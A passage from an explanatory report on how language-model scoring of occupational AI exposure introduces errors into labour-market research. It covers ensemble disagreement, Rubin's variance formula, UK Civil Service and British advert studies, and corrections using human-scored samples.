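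*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) comes closer by covering exposure, use and performance together. In every major occupational group, the share of tasks that models predicted to be exposed was higher than the share with significant Claude use. The researchers also generated tests for individual occupations, whose results had an average rank agreement of 0.67 with *GDPval* scores for the same occupations. That figure compares two performance tests, so it doesn't show whether high exposure scores go with good performance.

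A direct check would start with a random sample of tasks from every exposure class, including E0. Some workers would do each task unaided, while others would correct AI output until it met the same standard. Several experienced graders, blind to the exposure scores and to how the work was done, would confirm that the quality was equal. Researchers could compare the difference in time with the rubric's threshold, and the E0 results would show how often the scoring model had missed a task that AI could already speed up.

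## How scoring errors affect labour-market findings

Economists mostly use exposure scores in regressions, for instance to test whether employers have cut hiring most where exposure is highest. Errors in the scores can hide a real effect, exaggerate it or create one that doesn't exist, depending on whether the errors are random or related to something else, such as pay or seniority.

### Random and systematic errors

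Suppose exposure really does reduce hiring, but each occupation's score is its true exposure plus a random error. Some of the occupations with high scores are then there by mistake, and so are some of those with low scores. The two groups differ less in true exposure than their scores suggest, so the difference in hiring between them looks too small for the difference in scores. If exposure is the only explanatory variable, the regression will on average give

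estimated effect = true effect × reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. With a reliability of 0.75, a true fall in hiring of 20% would look like a fall of 15%.

Random error in exposure scores makes the estimated effect of exposure too small, and adding other variables to the regression can make this worse. Suppose that random error makes up 10% of the variation in scores, and that the scores have a correlation of 0.82 with how many people in each occupation work from home. Controlling for home working removes 67% of the variation in scores (0.82 squared), but none of the random error. The error now makes up about 30% of the remaining variation, so the estimate is about 30% too small instead of 10%.

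Systematic scoring errors can bias the estimated effect of exposure in either direction. Suppose exposure has no effect on hiring, but a model scores senior jobs 0.2 too high. If employers cut senior hiring by 10% to save money, the regression will show that hiring fell more in jobs with higher scores. If the model had scored senior jobs too low, the same cuts would have made exposure appear to increase hiring. A larger sample wouldn't remove the bias, because the model would make the same error on the added senior jobs.

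Some scoring errors are harmless in a regression. Scoring every job 0.1 too high doesn't change the estimated effect of exposure. Squeezing the scores closer together changes the estimated effect of one unit of exposure but not of one standard deviation, which is one reason researchers often report the effect per standard deviation. If exposure is the outcome a study tries to explain, random errors make the estimate less precise but don't shrink it.

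### An index with nine raters

Henseke and colleagues measured how much the choice of model matters by running their whole analysis nine times. The scores came from three Gemini models, five GPT models and one GLM model. The workers' ratings of each activity's importance, which served as weights, came from the British Skills and Employment Surveys of 3,304 people in 2017 and 5,784 in 2023–24:

job score = sum of (importance × activity score) ÷ sum of importance.

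Suppose a job has two essential activities, each with an importance of 1, that score 0.6 and 0.2, and a third with an importance of 0.5 that scores 0.8. Its exposure is (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.4) ÷ 2.5 = 0.48. The surveys' 44 activities cover only about a third of working hours, and the index assumes that the rest of the job is similar.

The nine models produced very different exposure scores. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38% across models, and average exposure ranged from 0.29 to 0.46. Their rankings of jobs were much more similar, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92 for pairs of models. Henseke and colleagues therefore used each job's position in the ranking instead of its score.

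About 28% of the variation between models was typical of one developer or one version of a model. The other 72% was specific to how one model scored one activity in one occupation group, so averaging raised reliability from 0.75 for one model to 0.96 for all nine. As with the Civil Service ensemble, neither figure accounts for errors that all the models share. Scores from different versions of Gemini also differed about as much as scores from different developers' models, so a panel with one model from each company would miss part of the variation.

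### Adding the disagreement to the margin of error

Running each regression nine times gives nine estimates. Henseke and colleagues report their range and their average, and calculate the uncertainty of the average with a formula that the statistician Donald Rubin developed for missing data:

total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × B.

W is the average squared standard error of the separate estimates, B is the variance between the estimates, and m is the number of models. If the models lead to similar estimates, B is small and the choice of model hardly matters, but the margin of error grows as the estimates move further apart.

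The formula normally applies to random draws, but the researchers chose these nine models deliberately. Its result therefore covers disagreement among these nine, and another model could fall outside it.

### Does the British index measure exposure?

The 2023–24 survey also asked workers whether they used AI software. Henseke and colleagues compared workers in the same broad occupational class whose exposure differed by one interquartile range, the distance between a job a quarter of the way up the exposure ranking and one three quarters of the way up. The more exposed worker was 22.6 percentage points more likely to report using AI. Exposure had no clear relationship with using automated machinery, which makes sense because the index measures exposure to language models.

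Controlling for workers' use of other technology reduced the gap in AI use by about a third, to 14.9 points. Controlling instead for nine existing exposure measures left a gap of 15.4 points. The index therefore contains some information about AI use that neither workers' use of other technology nor the existing measures provide.

However, workers and models may have learned about AI from the same public discussion. If people often talk about AI as a problem-solving tool, a model may score problem solving too high, and workers may be more likely to call their problem-solving software AI. The scores and the survey answers would then agree even if both were wrong.

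Records of AI use avoid the workers' side of this problem. Henseke and colleagues matched 630 groups of conversations with Claude to the survey's activities. Activities one interquartile range higher in exposure were about half an interquartile range higher in Claude use. But newer models may have been trained on reports of how people use AI. In one of six comparisons between older and newer models, scores had shifted towards activities for which people already used Claude. This could be because the newer model had learned from such reports, or because it assessed the work more accurately.

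The researchers also applied their method to an OECD survey that asks about different tasks. The rankings from the two surveys had a correlation of 0.94 across broad groups of occupations and industries. The ranking evidently doesn't depend on the wording of one questionnaire, although an error that language models share could affect the scores for both surveys.

### Which British findings survive

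Several findings hold whichever model does the scoring. Workers in the two more skilled groups of occupations were on average 37 percentile points higher in the exposure ranking than those in the two less skilled groups, and the gap was at least 31 points with every model. The average job also moved up the ranking by 4.5 points between 2017 and 2023–24. Nearly all of this rise came from growth in exposed occupations, not from changes in what people in those occupations did.

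The pay result also changes little with the choice of model. Using data on 279,709 employees, the researchers compared occupations one interquartile range apart in exposure. Between 2023 and early 2026, relative pay in the more exposed occupations was about 2% lower than in 2022. All nine models gave almost the same figure, and their disagreement accounted for only 5% of the total variance. But the pay gap had already narrowed by 2.7% between 2017–19 and 2022, so the later fall may have nothing to do with AI, even though the models agree on its size.

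The result for job adverts depends on remote work. Occupations that AI could affect are mostly ones that people can do from home, and the correlation between the two is 0.82. Demand for these jobs may have changed after the pandemic for reasons unrelated to AI. The table compares new adverts after 2022 with those in 2022, for a difference of one interquartile range in exposure:

| | Without a control for remote work | With the control |
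|---|---|---|
| Average of the nine estimates | −13% | +10% |
| Models with a significant fall | 9 | 0 |
| Models with a significant rise | 0 | 7 |
| Share of variance due to disagreement between models | 92% | 98% |

With the control, the nine estimates range from −0.015 to +0.167 on the logarithmic scale of the regression. A typical standard error for one model is only 0.009, so most researchers who used a single model would have reported a precise increase. Rubin's formula gives a very different picture:

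total variance = 0.00009 + (1 + 1/9) × 0.00421 = 0.00477.

The standard error is the square root of this, 0.069, more than seven times as large. The average estimate of 0.094 is then not statistically distinguishable from zero. Controlling for remote work removed most of the variation on which the models agreed, leaving the regression to rely on their differences.

### Hiring in the UK Civil Service

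Ledingham and colleagues used their eight-model ensemble to study adverts in 949 Civil Service occupations from October 2019 to March 2026. They calculated each occupation's exposure from adverts published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so later changes in how managers wrote adverts could not affect it. The regression allows for permanent differences between occupations and for changes that affect all of them in the same month. It then estimates how much postings changed after the release for each standard deviation of extra exposure:

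| Period | Change in postings | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to October 2023 | −4.8% | 0.057 |
| November 2023 to October 2024 | −10.4% | below 0.001 |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | −10.4% | below 0.001 |
| November 2025 to March 2026 | −11.5% | 0.001 |

A standard deviation is only 0.048 on the scale from 0 to 1. The percentages apply to an occupation with three posts a month, so a fall of 10.4% means about one fewer post every three months.

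The fall in the second year remained when the researchers left out the 50 largest occupations or weighted the tasks in each advert differently. It also remained when they allowed for a separate change in junior administrative grades, which were included in a government plan to reduce staff numbers. However, none of their robustness checks repeats the regression with each model's scores, and the British advert results show why that would be useful.

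The study has no data on which teams adopted AI, so it can't show whether AI caused the fall in hiring. Relative postings for exposed occupations had also begun to fall before ChatGPT's release, and were significantly lower in the last 14 months before it than in the year to September 2020. Ledingham and colleagues suggest that the pandemic may have distorted the earlier period, and argue that a change before the release can't explain the later fall.

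That argument does not rule out the continuation of an earlier decline. When the researchers compared the second year with only July 2021 to November 2022, the regression coefficient was −1.78 instead of −2.18. If exposed occupations had kept declining at their pre-release rate, the coefficient would have been about −1.3, so the earlier trend could account for roughly 70% of the fall. But a steady trend would also have deepened the fall in the third year, which did not happen.

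Ledingham and colleagues also checked published staff numbers. These fell more in exposed occupations, but the difference was not statistically significant. The check had at most six annual figures for each occupation, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the hiring result. The two results could also differ because an organisation needs fewer adverts to keep the same number of staff when fewer people resign.

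### Why predicting hiring doesn't validate a score

A score can predict hiring without measuring AI exposure, so the Civil Service result does not show that the exposure scores are right. If a change in remote work caused the fall in British job adverts, an index of how much time people spend at a desk would have predicted it too.

Interest rates are another possible cause. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis by Iscenko and Millet of highly exposed occupations in the United States, many of them in finance, information and professional services. Adverts for these jobs began to fall before ChatGPT's release, around the time the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates sharply.

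A valid score could also fail to predict hiring. If AI halves the time it takes to write a report, an employer may ask for twice as many reports and keep the same number of staff. A researcher who chooses between two exposure indices by checking which one predicts job losses assumes that exposure causes job losses, which is usually what the researcher is trying to find out.

A better test would use a prediction that is specific to AI. For example, if two departments employ people in the same occupations but only one has introduced AI tools, hiring for exposed work should change more in the department with the tools. Even if this prediction failed, either the scores or the theory about hiring could be wrong, because the test depends on both.

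### Changes in the adverts themselves

Employers may also rewrite jobs as AI spreads. In Wang and colleagues' sample of US adverts from January 2021 to June 2025, average exposure peaked at 0.415 in early 2022, fell to 0.378 in 2023 and then partly recovered. It can fall because employers advertise fewer exposed jobs, or because the jobs they advertise contain fewer exposed tasks. To separate these, the researchers grouped adverts by occupation, industry and seniority, and compared each later period with 2021:

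change in average exposure = Σ(w₁ − w₀)E₀ + Σw₀(E₁ − E₀) + Σ(w₁ − w₀)(E₁ − E₀).

Here w is a group's share of all adverts, E is its average exposure, and 0 and 1 mark the earlier and later periods. The first sum is the effect of hiring for different jobs, the second is the effect of changing the tasks within jobs, and the third arises when both happen together.

Suppose analysts and drivers each make up half of all adverts, with exposures of 0.6 and 0.2. Later, analysts make up 40% of adverts and their exposure has fallen to 0.5, while drivers' exposure is unchanged. The average falls from 0.40 to 0.32. The shift in adverts from analysts to drivers contributes −0.04, and the change in analysts' tasks contributes −0.05. The third sum adds back 0.01, because the fall in analysts' exposure now affects a smaller share of adverts.

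From the third quarter of 2023, hiring for different jobs accounted for 52% of the fall in exposure, changed tasks for 39.5%, and the combination of the two for 8.5%. Hiring for different jobs accounted for more among senior jobs, at 70.8%. Among junior jobs, all three contributed meaningfully to the change.

The same models processed adverts from every year, so a change of rater can't explain these trends. A constant error, such as scoring every advert 0.1 too high, wouldn't affect them either, but an error that changed over time would. For example, if employers began to use AI to write adverts, the descriptions might emphasise teamwork and judgement more, and the model would score the jobs as less exposed even if nobody's work had changed. Having people score a random sample of adverts from each year would show whether the model's error had changed.

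### Are senior jobs more exposed?

The relationship between exposure and seniority is especially important, because economists disagree about whether AI is reducing opportunities for junior workers. The two versions of the Civil Service study give different answers:

| | December 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Average of eight models |
| Definition | Potential automation with "GPT technology" | Share of the content that current AI could perform |
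| Number of tasks | 1,542,411 | 2,729,344 |
| Average task score | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Result by grade | 47% of Senior Civil Service roles fell in the least exposed group, against 21% of roles in the most junior grades | Average exposure varied only from 0.30 to 0.37 between grades |

In December 2025, Ledingham and colleagues concluded that senior roles were less exposed because they involved more leadership and judgement. In the August 2026 version, grade made little difference to exposure. The model, the definition and the sample had all changed, so it isn't possible to say which change caused the different result. The two versions also used different statistics, since the first grouped roles by how much exposure varied between their tasks as well as by their average exposure.

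The researchers could separate the effects of the model and the prompt by scoring one set of adverts four times, with the old and new models each using the old and new prompts. If the seniority gap appeared only under the old prompt, the definition would be the likely cause. Running the new method on the old sample would show how much the extra adverts mattered.

Wang and colleagues found a third pattern in the United States, where senior adverts had an average exposure of 0.58, compared with 0.43 for junior adverts and 0.38 for those in between. American employers may well give senior staff different work than the Civil Service does, and the study used a rubric based on time saved. But if part of the difference comes from how models judge senior work, that systematic error could reverse a finding about junior hiring.

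### Correcting scores with a human sample

Researchers can estimate a model's systematic error by asking people to score a random sample of the same tasks. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues set out one way to use such a sample in *Prediction-powered inference* (2023). For an average, the formula is

corrected average = model's average for all tasks + average of (human score − model score) in the sample.

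Suppose a model gives a million tasks an average score of 0.39. People then score 400 of them, chosen at random, and their scores average 0.04 higher than the model's for the same tasks. The corrected average is 0.39 + 0.04 = 0.43.

The human scores alone would also give an unbiased estimate, but a less precise one. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.20 for the human scores and 0.10 for the gaps between human and model scores. With 400 human-scored tasks, the standard error is 0.20 ÷ √400 = 0.010 for the human scores alone and 0.10 ÷ √400 = 0.005 for the corrected average. People would have to score 1,600 tasks to reach the same precision without the model. If the model were so poor that the gaps varied more than the human scores, this simple version of the correction would make the estimate less precise.

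Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues proposed in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), lets some tasks have a higher chance of selection than others. Each task gets an adjusted score:

adjusted score = model score + (R ÷ π) × (human score − model score).

R is 1 if a person scored the task and 0 otherwise, and π is the chance that the researchers would select it for scoring. A scored task that had a 1% chance of selection counts as a hundred tasks, and one with a 10% chance counts as ten. Researchers could therefore sample more of the clerical tasks on which models disagree without giving them too much influence on the result. They must set these chances in advance and give every task a chance above zero.

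An adjusted score is useful only as part of an average. If the model scores a task 0.4, a person scores it 0.5, and the task had a 1% chance of being selected for human scoring, the adjusted score is 10.4. Using these scores as the explanatory variable in a regression would add a great deal of random error. Researchers instead correct the averages used to calculate the regression slope, such as the average squared score and the average of score times hiring.

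A correction to the overall average can also miss errors that matter for a particular question. Suppose half the tasks in the earlier example are junior and half are senior:

| | Model average | Human minus model | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior tasks | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Senior tasks | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| All tasks | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.43 |

Adding 0.04 to every score would still leave junior work looking more exposed, but correcting each group separately makes it look less exposed. Separate corrections require enough human scores in each group. The 71 tasks in the Civil Service's expert test came from only ten roles, too few to correct the scores grade by grade.

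Both methods treat the human score as the truth, but the Civil Service specialists often disagreed with each other. If their errors average out to zero, the corrected average is still right, though less precise. If the specialists share a bias, the correction adds that bias to the result. A panel of AI developers and a panel of labour-market experts could therefore produce different corrected averages, each an accurate estimate of what people like those on the panel would say.

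Random human errors cause more trouble when exposure is an explanatory variable. They inflate the average squared score, which shrinks the estimated effect, just as random model errors do. One solution is to have two people score each sampled task independently and use the product of their two scores in place of the squared score. The random errors then cancel on average, but mistakes that both people make do not.
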